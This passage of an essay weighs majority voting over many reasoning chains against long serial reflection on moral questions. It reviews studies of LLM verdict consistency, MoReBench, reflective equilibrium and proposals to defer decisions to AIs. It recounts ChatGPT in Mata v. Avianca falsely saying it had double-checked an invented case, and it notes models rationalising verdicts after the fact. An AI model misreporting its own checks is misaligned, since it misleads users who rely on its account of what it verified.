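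Madur also tested whether irrelevant details about the people involved, such as their race, religion or nationality, changed a verdict. The test used ten sets of three scenarios that differed only in such details. With thinking on, the number of sets with conflicting verdicts fell from three to one for DeepSeek and from two to one each for GPT-5.5 and Qwen. It stayed at one each for Claude and Gemini. Madur recommends thinking mode where fairness matters. No model got worse on this test, but the whole improvement comes from four sets. On ten pairs of reworded scenarios, Claude and DeepSeek each went from ten consistent pairs to nine with thinking on.

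### How much a vote could change

A majority vote can change a verdict only if repeated samples disagree. In Madur's data, the three samples from a given model and mode disagreed on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios. When two samples agree and the third differs, the majority verdict differs from that of a single random sample one time in three, so voting would have changed at most two or three verdicts in 100.

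This stability is partly a result of the settings for Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen, which Madur ran at temperature zero, so that the software always chose the most probable token. Claude and GPT-5.5 ran at their normal settings and also stayed within the limit of seven. Three samples can miss a lopsided split, since a model that answers yes 90% of the time will give three matching answers in 73% of cases. But they would usually reveal a closer split, such as the 70 to 30 in the example of the doctor and the patient's partner, where three samples would disagree 63% of the time. So few of these scenarios can have divided Claude or GPT-5.5 that evenly.

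A larger study found more variation. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models without long reasoning 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models blamed the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or declined to give a verdict. Each model judged every post three times, with some randomness in its sampling. GPT-4.1's three verdicts differed on 3.9% of the posts and DeepSeek V3's on 13.4%, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B in between. By the same one-in-three arithmetic, a vote over three runs would overturn a single run's verdict on roughly 1% to 5% of posts.

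A close vote among the samples was still a sign that the verdict depended on how someone had told the story. The researchers drew 15 samples on each of 200 posts and checked whether the spread of verdicts predicted how easily changes to the text would alter them. When nearly all the samples agreed, a change altered the verdict in an estimated 15% to 25% of cases. When they split about 65 to 35, the estimate rose to between 35% and 55%.

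### Rewording the question

Some changes of wording altered many more verdicts than repeated sampling did. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had another model rewrite each post in 11 ways while keeping the conflict the same. Small edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, altered 7.5% of verdicts, which is about what the models' own randomness would produce. Retelling the story from a different point of view altered 24.3%. Voting over many samples of the original post would not fix this, because every sample would be based on the same version of the story.

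Other additions brought in new information or rhetoric, so a changed verdict was not always a mistake. In one post, the narrator had questioned a girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which made her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one. When the researchers replaced the closing question with a statement that the narrator had done nothing wrong, three of the four blamed the narrator.

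The format also affected verdicts. In the standard format, the model gave its verdict before its explanation. Asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts on a sample of 100 unedited posts. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the developer's standing instructions changed about as many (22.5%), though their placement has no bearing on the moral question. The first result may therefore not be an effect of reasoning.

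Removing the fixed list of verdicts had an even larger effect. When the models could respond freely, 55% of the verdicts changed, and the share of answers that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Some of this difference may come from the difficulty of categorizing free answers, since two people who did so agreed only 66% of the time. The result still matters for voting, because requiring a verdict that software can count may produce a judgment the model would not have given in a free response.

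Longer reasoning did not remove the sensitivity to format. Four reasoning models judged 1,200 original and edited posts in several formats, and 19.4% of their verdicts changed with the format. The rate was 17.2% for o3-mini and 22.9% for QwQ-32B, which often reconsidered its answer. Across three of these models, posts that led a model to recheck its reasoning in every format got the same verdict each time in 37.9% of cases, compared with 76.2% for posts that prompted no rechecking. The rechecking may not have caused the instability, because different models tended to recheck on the same posts. Harder dilemmas probably caused both, much as hard mathematics problems produce chains that are both long and wrong.

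Models can also contradict themselves when told to follow a single ethical theory. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) gave three small open models three versions of each scenario and asked them to reason as deontologists, utilitarians or virtue ethicists, who focus on character. The researchers translated the answers into statements of formal logic about what is obligatory, permissible or forbidden, then checked each pair of answers for contradictions. Contradiction rates ranged from negligible to 78%, depending on the theory and the scenario.

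This result is compatible with Madur's, where the models gave matching verdicts on at least nine of ten reworded pairs. Madur compared only the final yes or no, while Nokhiz and colleagues compared everything the answers asserted, and two answers can reach the same verdict from incompatible principles. Nokhiz and colleagues also used smaller models, and their versions of each question raised slightly different moral tensions, so some of the contradictions may be reasonable.

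### Reasoning before acting

A model can also be inconsistent by doing what it says is wrong. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, tested this with scenarios in which breaking a rule brings some advantage. In one, Dana has to enter a hospital's average emergency wait, which is 38 minutes. A figure below 30 would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's. When asked what Dana should do, the small model OLMo-3-7B consistently chose the true figure. When told that it was Dana and had to choose immediately, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs. A majority vote over those runs would have returned the false figure, which the model judged wrong to enter.

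Reasoning before acting reduced rule-breaking choices in the two models that showed the problem. In one group of runs, the models had up to 512 tokens to consider what was at stake. In a control group, they had the same limit but only restated the situation, so the comparison separates the effect of the reasoning's content from that of its length. Relative to the control, thinking about the stakes lowered the probability of the rule-breaking action by 7.7 percentage points for OLMo-3 and 35 points for Llama-3.1-8B. OLMo-3 rarely finished within the limit, so the two figures are not directly comparable. For OLMo-3, restating the situation with one added sentence that named the relevant norm produced about a third of the effect.

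In those scenarios, following the rule was usually the less harmful choice, so Reblitz-Richardson had Claude and GPT write new ones where following the rule caused more harm, and kept 264 of them. The model being tested could follow a written approval rule and let an absent person suffer a loss, or openly break the rule and prevent the loss. It could also contact the person in charge of approvals, which respected the rule but came too late to prevent the loss.

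Reasoning made all three models tested less likely to prevent the loss. The reasoning model gpt-oss-20b chose to break the rule in 140 of 258 scenarios when it had to answer at once and in 65 after reasoning. OLMo-3 moved towards following the rule, while Llama-3.1 moved towards contacting the approver. The test covered only small open models and a narrow type of dilemma, but the same kind of deliberation that stopped a model from falsifying hospital records also stopped it from protecting someone. Reblitz-Richardson checked ten of the scenarios and preferred breaking the rule in nine.

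### Closer to human answers on one question, further away on another

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, compared models with people on decisions about scarce medical treatment. In the scenario, two patients need the same kidney, and one has damaged their own health by smoking, drinking or taking drugs. The researchers asked how responsible that patient was and who should get the kidney. They tested 12 models, seven with thinking both on and off, in ten separate sessions per condition. Individual models often repeated their most common answer, so a majority vote would again have changed little.

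Reasoning raised the ratings of the patient's responsibility in five of the seven model families, bringing them closer to human ratings, but it did not bring decisions about who should get the kidney closer to human decisions. In an earlier study, 67.6% of human participants gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit. Models with reasoning did so 9.4% of the time, and models without it 24.7%. In most other cases, the models chose between the patients at random. When models from the same family were compared directly, reasoning left this preference for random choice in place or strengthened it slightly.

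Whether the models reasoned badly depends on whether past behaviour should affect who gets treatment, and Hosseini and colleagues note that there is no consensus that it should. The models also rated deciding by the patient's behaviour as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 compared with 3.9 on a seven-point scale. Most of the written chains that called the patient highly responsible and then chose at random gave equal treatment as the reason for setting that responsibility aside. The human participants came mostly from Western and educated populations, and their answers are useful for comparison but don't establish which verdict is correct.

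In a small informal test posted on an online forum, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy and confidence on moral questions both tended to fall as it was prompted to reflect more. The author gave the model 100 questions from each of three sets and averaged the results over three runs. One set has yes-or-no questions about everyday conduct, duties and virtues, and another involves identifying the moral of a fable. Both have official answers. The third does not, so the author recorded only the model's confidence on it. The author used four prompts with increasing amounts of reflection, from an immediate answer to a two-stage review, and tried each with extended thinking off and on.

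The more reflective prompts also told the model to argue against its initial view, which may have led it to abandon correct answers. With an earlier, more combative version of the two-stage prompt, the model scored about 30% on the yes-or-no questions, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Scores rose to between 60% and 70% after the author toned the prompts down, but some of that pressure may have remained. Scores also fell with extended thinking alone, mainly on the fables, which test reading comprehension as much as ethics. The study used one model, small samples and questions that may have been in the model's training data, so it is only weak evidence that overlong reasoning hurts performance on moral tests as it does on simple tasks.

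### Discussion between copies of a model

Operators can also combine parallel and serial computation by letting several copies of a model discuss a question. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, tested six models alone and in groups of two or three copies. The groups were told to work towards a shared judgment and exchanged views for six rounds. Each copy then reflected privately and rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable the proposed action was.

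Groups were more willing than single models to accept directly harming one person to benefit several others, such as pushing someone to their death to save five people. On these dilemmas, the odds of a higher rating were about 80% greater in groups. All six models shifted in this direction, although GPT-4.1 did so clearly only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was less direct, as when someone flips a switch.

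Discussion changed the ratings in a way that plain sampling could not, because a vote among copies that never communicated would have stayed close to the single model's usual verdict. But the exchange of views may not have caused the change. The groups also produced several more rounds of reasoning than the single models and were aiming for consensus, and either could have moved the ratings.

Human groups show a similar shift, which earlier research traced to greater attention to consequences. The shift in model groups apparently has a different cause. Keshmirian and colleagues found either less sensitivity to moral norms or more equal concern for strangers and friends, depending on the model. A utilitarian might welcome the new verdicts and a deontologist might reject them, and the experiment cannot show which of them is right.

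### Scoring the argument instead of the verdict

*MOREBENCH* (2025) scores the reasoning in a response, so it doesn't need a correct verdict. It contains 1,000 moral dilemmas and 23,018 criteria written by 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy. Each dilemma has at least 20 criteria, weighted by importance. In one case, an AI chess tutor has to decide whether to give students fewer hints before a championship. A response earns credit for recognising that students who stop thinking for themselves may play worse in tournaments, and can lose credit for harmful advice. The final score is roughly the weighted share of criteria that the response satisfies.

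A language model, gpt-oss-120b, scored the written chains of 14 reasoning models, or summaries of them where the developer hides the full text. In a check on 100 dilemmas, its marks matched an expert's about as well as a second expert's did. On average, the chains satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about weighing conflicting considerations.

Models' scores correlated only weakly with their results on tests of mathematics, programming, general knowledge and user preference. The correlations ranged from −0.245 to 0.216, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect positive one. With only 14 models, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate relationship, but the results don't support the assumption that a model that reasons well about contest problems will also reason well about moral ones.

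The findings on length are harder to interpret. In three of the five model families, the smallest model scored highest. The researchers suggest that small models have to write out reasoning that larger ones can do internally, and so mention more of the listed points. Since any longer text has more chances to satisfy a criterion, they also calculated a corrected score:

corrected score = score × 1,000 / length in characters

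| Model | Length of reasoning (characters) | Score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 3,691 | 70.3 | 19.0 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 3,895 | 61.3 | 15.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1,272 | 50.9 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2,705 | 36.1 | 13.3 |

The correction moves Claude from third place in this table to first, but it is very severe, since a flawless chain of 4,000 characters could score no more than 25. The corrected scores therefore favor short chains at least as much as good reasoning. The original scores do not show that length alone is enough for a high score. Across all 14 models, the correlation between length and score is only about 0.3, and Gemini wrote twice as much as Claude for a much lower score. For models that hide their chains, the lengths are those of the summaries. Testing whether longer reasoning improves moral arguments would require varying the length within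 one model, which this comparison did not do.

Even a reliable measure of argument quality would not show which verdict to accept. The researchers asked experts to write strong arguments for opposite actions in 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on a scale up to 1, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers wanted the scores to be equal because the criteria are meant to reward good reasoning on either side.

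The same arguments had a large effect when the researchers inserted them into models' chains in place of the models' own reasoning. An argument for the action a model had already chosen changed its decision in at most about 10% of cases, while an argument for the opposite action changed it in 81% to 92%, depending on the model. This test doesn't measure how often a model would come up with the opposing argument by itself. But the experts had made a strong case for each side, so a model could reverse most of these verdicts with almost no change in its score.

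## Parallel verdicts or serial reflection on moral questions

Nobody seems to have compared majority voting over many reasoning chains with one longer chain on moral questions, using equal compute. Such a comparison couldn't show which method is right more often, because moral questions have no answer key. Advice on which method to use for them therefore has to draw on results from mathematics and other subjects with checkable answers. Some of those results are pure arithmetic and hold for any verdicts that software can count. Others depend on features of mathematics problems that moral questions may lack, so extending them to ethics is conjecture.

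### What a thousand verdicts reveal

In the example of the doctor and the infected patient, the model answered in 700 of 1,000 samples that the doctor may warn the patient's partner. The typical sampling error is about 1.4 percentage points, so the majority would almost certainly still be yes in a million samples. A large vote returns the model's most common verdict, whether or not a correct verdict exists.

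A large vote also removes random errors. A few chains might contain the mistaken assumption that the partner already knows about the infection, but the chains without that mistake will outvote them.

Voting can't remove a bias the model learned in training, because even the careful chains share it. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay for Forethought, quotes Evan Williams's challenge to name a society other than our own that did not practise oppressive discrimination, launch unnecessary wars or sanction torture. Present-day writing probably contains moral errors too, and a model that has absorbed one from its training data is likely to repeat it in most of its samples.

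A yes-or-no verdict makes a shared bias more damaging, because every chain that errs gives the same wrong answer. Offering more options creates a different problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of chains call it wrong for the doctor to warn the partner, 35% call it permissible and 25% call it obligatory. A plurality vote returns "wrong", although 60% of the chains would allow the warning. The majority is split because an obligatory act is also a permissible one, whereas different answers to a sum don't overlap. Whoever writes the list of options can therefore decide the result.

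In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar considers a model whose single answers vary but whose answers over many samples converge on a clear result. Lazar asks whether the variation makes the model morally incompetent or whether the combined result is its true answer. He expects repeated sampling to produce a fairly coherent moral agent soon, one that may exist only while the software samples this way.

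One obstacle is what political theorists call the discursive dilemma. Suppose the doctor may warn the partner only if both a warning would prevent serious harm and preventing serious harm outweighs confidentiality. Three chains could then answer as follows.

| | Would a warning prevent serious harm? | Does that outweigh confidentiality? | May the doctor warn the partner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
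| Chain B | Yes | No | No |
| Chain C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each chain is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Voting question by question can produce a set of verdicts that no single chain contains. Sampling more chains would not help if they kept splitting this way.

Voting still has advantages on moral questions. The tally shows how divided the model is, which a single long chain with a confident ending does not. Another operator can repeat the vote and get nearly the same numbers. Short chains also leave less room for a clever but faulty argument to build up. These are good reasons to treat a vote as a measurement of the model's moral views, which is a more modest claim than that it finds the right verdict.

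### Collecting considerations instead of votes

High coverage is nearly useless for yes-or-no moral verdicts. A thousand samples will often include both answers, so one of them must be right, but nobody can tell which.

Considerations are easier to recognise. A reader can often see that an objection is new and relevant without knowing the correct verdict. One chain in 200 might point out that patients could stop coming for tests if they expect doctors to inform their partners. A point that appears in 0.5% of chains has no effect on the vote, yet the chance that it appears at least once in 1,000 chains is

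1 − 0.995<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 99.3%

This suggests that parallel runs on moral questions are better used to gather arguments and objections than to count verdicts. That is an extrapolation from coverage, and no experiment has shown that using them this way leads to better moral conclusions.

There is some evidence that models can identify more considerations than they mention when they answer. The best models satisfied about 60% to 70% of the experts' weighted criteria in MoReBench. Lazar and Menghang Zhu gave models the same instructions as the experts and asked them to write the criteria. Scores rose as high as 89% under the benchmark's own scoring method. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable because listing points is a different task from analysing a dilemma, but an operator who wants considerations should probably ask for them.

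Weighing a list of considerations takes further reasoning. The list will also omit any consideration the model never produces, however many samples the operator draws. Using different prompts and models can turn up more considerations.

Wei Dai, who writes about philosophical problems raised by AI, has suggested collecting parallel verdicts on an enormous scale. Dai imagines a civilisation that has plenty of computation but trusts neither its own philosophical ability nor that of its AI. It could simulate a diverse range of civilisations, which might not all make the same mistakes, and store the philosophical conclusions each one reaches. Simple programs would then gather statistics, such as what share of the civilisations think they have solved ethics, how many clusters of answers there are, and which kinds of civilisation reach which answers. Dai would gather these statistics before anyone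 read the arguments, because some might be dangerously persuasive.

The proposal combines serial and parallel computation. Each civilisation reflects serially over the course of its own history, and the statistics come from many histories in parallel. These statistics are clues about which ideas deserve attention, not votes on which ideas are true.

One critic asked why anyone who trusted an AI to pick out good reasoning from the simulations wouldn't ask it to do ten thousand years of philosophy itself. Dai replied that a direct request would not reveal the pattern of conclusions across civilisations. The results on shared errors suggest another difficulty, since simulations built by one AI could all share its blind spots.

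### Reflective equilibrium as a serial procedure

Reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls introduced in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), is a detailed philosophical account of what serial reflection might involve. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes it as repeatedly revising principles and judgments about cases to remove the conflicts between them, until they reach a stable state. A person may reject a principle that conflicts with a firm judgment, or change a judgment that conflicts with a well-supported principle.

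A wider version also brings in background theories from science and philosophy, which give the judgments and principles independent support, according to *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (2023). *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) adds that the initial judgments first pass through a filter for quality, consistency and bias. Applied to the doctor's case, the procedure might run like this:

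1. The starting judgment is that the doctor may warn the partner.
2. A principle that would explain this is that doctors may break confidence whenever doing so prevents harm.
3. Another patient admits to driving home tired after night shifts. The principle would let the doctor tell the police, which seems wrong.
4. A narrower principle requires the harm to be serious and likely, and to threaten a particular person whom the patient refuses to protect.
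5. In a further case, the partner has a history of violence, so a warning would endanger the patient. Either the principle needs another condition, or the doctor may warn even this partner.
6. Research on whether patients avoid tests when they expect disclosure could count against even the narrow principle.

The principle in step 4 is a response to the tired driver case, and the violent partner case tests that principle. Once a principle exists, fifty chains could each test it on a different case in parallel, but the revisions have to be made one after another.

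If a question needs thirty revisions, a chain with room for only one cannot complete them. Voting over many such chains won't combine their partial results, just as it didn't in the graph-search experiments. This is the best argument for serial reflection, but it rests on an analogy between moral questions and graph search, and nobody knows how many revisions a typical moral question needs. A model may also need fewer revisions than a person starting from nothing, because it learned from texts that contain the results of centuries of human reflection.

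Models seem to have conflicts worth removing. In a study with Elena Ajayi and Angelica Chowdhury, Lazar created 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement, where each version is more worth choosing than the last. Models put these rungs in the expected order about 97% of the time. The researchers then had the models choose between each rung and each of 30 unrelated statements, repeating every comparison 20 times. A coherent model should choose a higher rung at least as often as a lower one against the same alternative. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, and a model without the usual training as an assistant scored 10%.

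The experiment also shows how repeated sampling and reflection can work together. The researchers needed repeated samples to discover the incoherence, since one choice reveals very little about a preference. Deciding which preference to give up would then call for reflection.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* links greater coherence in language models to greater accuracy and truthfulness, both in theory and in experiments. This link is encouraging for questions with checkable answers, where most of a model's starting beliefs may be right. For ethics, it supports reflective equilibrium only if the model's moral starting points are mostly right too.

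### How long reflection can go wrong

A commenter on *For A Deep Reflection* objects that any step of reasoning might contain an error, so a thinker who takes many steps without checking them against the world risks a catastrophic mistake. If each step has a 99% chance of being sound and a single error ruins the conclusion, a chain of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time, and a chain of 1,000 steps almost never does.

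Reflective equilibrium is less fragile than this calculation implies, because a later case can expose an earlier mistake. Under the formula for repeated revision, the outcome depends on whether the model is more likely to correct a wrong conclusion than to abandon a right one, but nobody can measure either probability on moral questions.

*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a society that restricted physical progress while it reflected could lose some of its rationality and capacity for moral progress. A model that reasons alone for hours is in a far more extreme version of that situation, though the comparison is only suggestive.

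The worry that conclusions depend on the starting point is harder to answer. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a second guest essay for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog concedes that careful reasoning may only make beliefs more coherent, so that anyone who starts with mistaken beliefs stays mistaken. Someone certain that only members of one nation matter can remove every contradiction from that view and still hold it.

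The order of the steps can also affect the conclusion. Lukas Gloor's *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* calls a person's values under-defined if no uniquely correct way to identify them exists, even given all the facts. One sign would be that slightly different runs of the same reflection end with confidence in very different values. Gloor notes that an argument learned early can shape how someone judges later ones. This would be unusually easy to test in a language model, because an operator can restart the reflection with the same cases in another order. If the runs reach very different conclusions, a single run shows only one of several possible ones.

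A long chain may also build a case for the answer the model was inclined to give at the start. Lazar notes that current models easily produce ad hoc justifications for any side of a problem. Asking the model to check itself does not always help. During the 2023 lawsuit *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a precedent it had supplied was real. ChatGPT replied that it had double-checked and the case existed, but it had invented the case. Newer models make this kind of mistake less often, and lawyers can look up a precedent in a database, but there is no database for checking whether a model made up a moral principle to suit its verdict.

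Lazar answers that coherence makes rationalisation harder. A model can easily justify one verdict, but a justification that also has to fit its other verdicts is more likely to reflect what guides the model. This is a good reason to have a long chain test each principle on cases that weren't chosen to support it.

These problems are serious because moral reasoning has no verifier. Tillman expects very long reasoning to help most where a model can recognise partial progress, which is hard when revising a moral theory. In the discussion of Dai's essay *The Long (Self-)Correction*, one commenter compares the situation to factorising an enormous number. After a century of computation, a searcher has found the factors 2 and 7. A stranger provides another factor, which anyone can confirm by division, but then uses hypnosis to convince the searcher that the whole answer is 2 × 2. Even a careful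 process can lack crucial information, and it has to distinguish helpful influences from harmful ones.

Another commenter replied that a number has the same factors no matter how anyone looks for them, whereas moral values might be whatever a person's own reflection produces. On that view, a process that the person endorses cannot miss the right answer in the same way. This disagreement affects how to spend computation, because long reflection might miss moral facts that exist independently of it. If there are no such facts, the main question is which process of reflection to endorse, and more computation alone cannot settle that.

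*For A Deep Reflection* gives a general argument for more thinking. If extra reflection did not improve decisions, people should reflect less than they do now, because they are unlikely to be reflecting exactly the right amount already. This shows that changing the amount of reflection would probably help, but not that a thousand times as much would. In the experiments on counting fruit, some models did worse with more reasoning even on a trivial question.

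Bentham's Bulldog replies to pessimists more directly, arguing that humans know some things they cannot verify, such as that logical positivism, a once popular theory of meaning, is false. Evolution did not select people for philosophical accuracy, so this knowledge must come from more general abilities, which AI might also acquire. The argument makes it plausible in principle that AI could make progress without a verifier, but it provides no test for whether a particular chain of reasoning has done so.

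### Substitutes for an answer key

Bentham's Bulldog estimates about a 60% chance that AIs could, in principle, find the correct answers to major moral questions, and describes two ways to develop such AIs.

One proposal is for human philosophers to grade AIs on how well they reason, not on whether they reach the philosophers' own conclusions. Developers use the grades to make more capable AIs, which then grade the next generation, and so on. This works only if each grader can recognise philosophy better than its own, as many readers can recognise a great philosopher's work without being able to match it. Good grades might still not settle which verdict is right, since the MoReBench experts wrote equally high-scoring arguments for opposite actions. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges this problem, conceding that an ideal Kantian may be neither better nor worse at philosophy than an ideal utilitarian.

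The other plan comes from Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to form beliefs in different ways. For example, some would rely more on intuition, and others would put more weight on simplicity. The developers would find out which AI does best on questions with checkable answers, such as scientific problems and forecasts, and then ask it about ethics.

Shulman's plan assumes that methods that work well in one area also work well in another, as does any transfer from mathematics benchmarks to moral philosophy. MoReBench scores correlate only weakly with results on other tests, which gives some reason to doubt this assumption, though not a strong one, because none of the models was superintelligent. Bentham's Bulldog also accepts that ethics may require the right starting intuitions, which success in forecasting would not guarantee.

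Both plans would treat agreement among different AIs as evidence of truth. This is much better than polling one model a thousand times, but its value depends on how different the AIs are. When nine language models judged the same items, their errors were so similar that their nine votes were worth about two independent votes.

In the essay on handing decisions to AI, Bentham's Bulldog goes further and argues that reflective AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that deferring to whatever emerges from unlimited reflection could be disastrous, so the AIs would first have to show that they have no hidden aims, are skilled at philosophy, hold fairly stable preferences and remain willing to change their values for good reasons. They would also need a record of good decisions when less was at stake. One safeguard would be to consult several different AIs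 and hand over decisions only if they reached a consensus.

If there are no moral facts, Bentham's Bulldog would have the AIs act as a parliament of the theories that people would hold after ideal reflection. Each theory would have seats in proportion to its support, so if half of humanity would come to think that only total welfare matters, that theory would have half the seats. The parliament would therefore count considered positions instead of first reactions. Reflecting before voting would make sense for a language model too, although nobody has tested whether it gives better results.

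Critics might worry that reflection will push AIs towards tidy theories with conclusions that people hate. Bentham's Bulldog replies that if rationality requires coherence, people should welcome the pressure towards it, and if it doesn't, an AI that is good at philosophy will see no reason to pursue it. The second half seems doubtful, because training could make an AI favor tidy theories whether or not they are justified.

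Dai is more doubtful that humanity mainly lacks time to think. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that people are bad at philosophy, overconfident about their ability, driven by status and easy to manipulate, and that fixing these flaws will take a long process that might fail. Dai's main reason for hope is that humans have somehow made progress on such problems over a very long time, and might continue if nobody gains the power to derail it.

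A commenter attributes much of that progress to ideas spreading through a network of people with different blind spots, who can point out one another's mistakes. In such a network, many people pursue their own lines of thought and can correct each other along the way, unlike in a vote among isolated chains or in one long chain. The commenter adds that handing much of society's thinking to AI could leave the network dominated by a few prolific sources that keep giving similar answers. Toby Ord replied that Dai's proposal and the long reflection are parts of the same thing, and that he too sees moral progress as a messy process involving philosophy, politics, civil society and religion.

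Any serial process also needs a stopping point. The forum entry *Long reflection* collects proposed lengths for humanity's reflection, from centuries to millions of years. Yannick Muehlhaeuser, writing in 2023, prefers to look for signs that the reflection has finished. It could end when people become highly confident in one moral view, or when their views still differ but are compatible enough to negotiate a common framework.

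Muehlhaeuser thinks people should prepare most for the possibility that neither happens. They could agree on a time limit in advance, but it might be better to continue as long as new information and arguments are still changing people's minds. If they still disagreed after that, they would divide resources or hand control to a winning coalition by a method chosen beforehand.

An operator could apply the same rule to a model and stop when its principles and verdicts no longer change. But Rance and colleagues found that a model whose answers have stopped changing may be stuck on wrong ones, so it would be safer to test its conclusion against new objections from other chains before accepting it.

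### A million tokens on the moral weight of insects

The question of how much an insect's pain matters compared with a human's is a demanding test for either method, because it mixes values with facts about insect brains. In a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser investigated which beings merit moral concern and found little agreement about which animals do.

Suppose an operator has a million output tokens to use on a moral question and enough chips to run every chain at once, each at 100 tokens a second. At $40 per million tokens, the total cost is $40 however the tokens are divided among chains. The table is based on the assumption that one round of reflection, in which the model tests a principle on a case and revises the principle, takes 2,000 tokens.

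| | 1,000 chains of 1,000 tokens | 10 chains of 100,000 tokens | One chain of 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | 10 seconds | about 17 minutes | about 2.8 hours |
| Look-backs at earlier tokens | about 500 million | about 50 billion | about 500 billion |
| Rounds of reflection per chain | less than one | up to 50 | up to 500 |
| Could deliver | The model's usual view and a long list of considerations | Ten developed positions to compare | One position tested on hundreds of cases |
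| Could not deliver | A principle revised after several tests | A precise estimate of how often each view wins | Evidence of where another run would end |

A thousand short chains would quickly show whether the model usually answers that insect pain matters at all. Asking each chain for an exact moral weight would work less well. Lazar warns that models are strongly biased towards numbers that are common in their training data, so if many chains answered 0.01, their agreement might reflect this bias.

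Forced choices avoid this problem. The operator could ask whether it is better to spare one human or a certain number of insects the same injury, and run 100 chains for each of ten numbers. The standard error at each number would be at most five percentage points. The number at which the majority answer changes would be a fair measure of the model's own view, but not of the moral weight of insects. Most people have never thought seriously about the suffering of wild animals, as Bentham's Bulldog points out, so the texts that shaped the model's view probably contain little careful thought about it.

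Each of the ten long chains could check a principle against its implications, which the short ones can't do. A chain might begin with the principle that anything able to detect and avoid damage can suffer. According to Open Philanthropy's report, fruit flies have sensors for harmful stimuli, but so do bacteria, and many personal computers have a sensor that detects overheating. The chain would then have to revise the principle or accept the very surprising conclusion that these computers can suffer.

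The next step in the chain might be an example from human surgery. A patient under local anaesthetic can watch an operation on their own hand and feel nothing, even though the damage sensors are intensely active. Detecting damage is therefore not enough for pain even in humans, and the next steps would have to address what else pain requires and whether a fly's brain provides it.

The operator could give the ten chains different starting points and see which ones matter. The choice of which unit stays fixed when averaging over moral theories is easy to overlook but could be decisive. The online essay *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* points out that the result can depend radically on this choice. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance to a theory on which an insect counts for a tenth of a human, and a 50% chance to one on which it counts for a millionth.

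| Fixed unit | Average value of the other | Insects that count as much as one human |
|---|---|---|
| A human counts as 1 | An insect counts for about 0.05 | about 20 |
| An insect counts as 1 | A human counts for about 500,000 | about 500,000 |

Both calculations use the same theories and probabilities, but their results differ by a factor of 25,000. A chain that starts with one unit could contain 99,000 more tokens of careful reasoning without revealing that the choice of unit determined its answer. Comparing chains that used different units would show this.

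Ten chains are too few for a meaningful vote. If each were equally likely to answer yes or no to a question, a split of 7 to 3 or wider would still occur about a third of the time. The chains also share a model, so even unanimous agreement might come from that model's training.

One very long chain would give the model room to find the conflict between the two units, examine several ways to resolve it and follow the consequences through other cases. The chain could also get stuck early or drift, and the operator would have no second run for comparison. Whether a particular model would gain anything from a million tokens depends on its training. Reasoning can't supply missing facts about insect brains, so the model should identify which observations would change its conclusion, however long the chain is.

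Judging by the results in mathematics, it would make sense to divide the budget. The operator could spend 100,000 tokens on 100 short chains that list considerations, then 800,000 on eight long chains that work through them from different starting assumptions. A final chain could use the last 100,000 tokens to compare the eight conclusions. This would take a little over half an hour. The final chain should report disagreements as well as any agreement, because averaging 20 and 500,000 insects would hide the choice that produced the two numbers.
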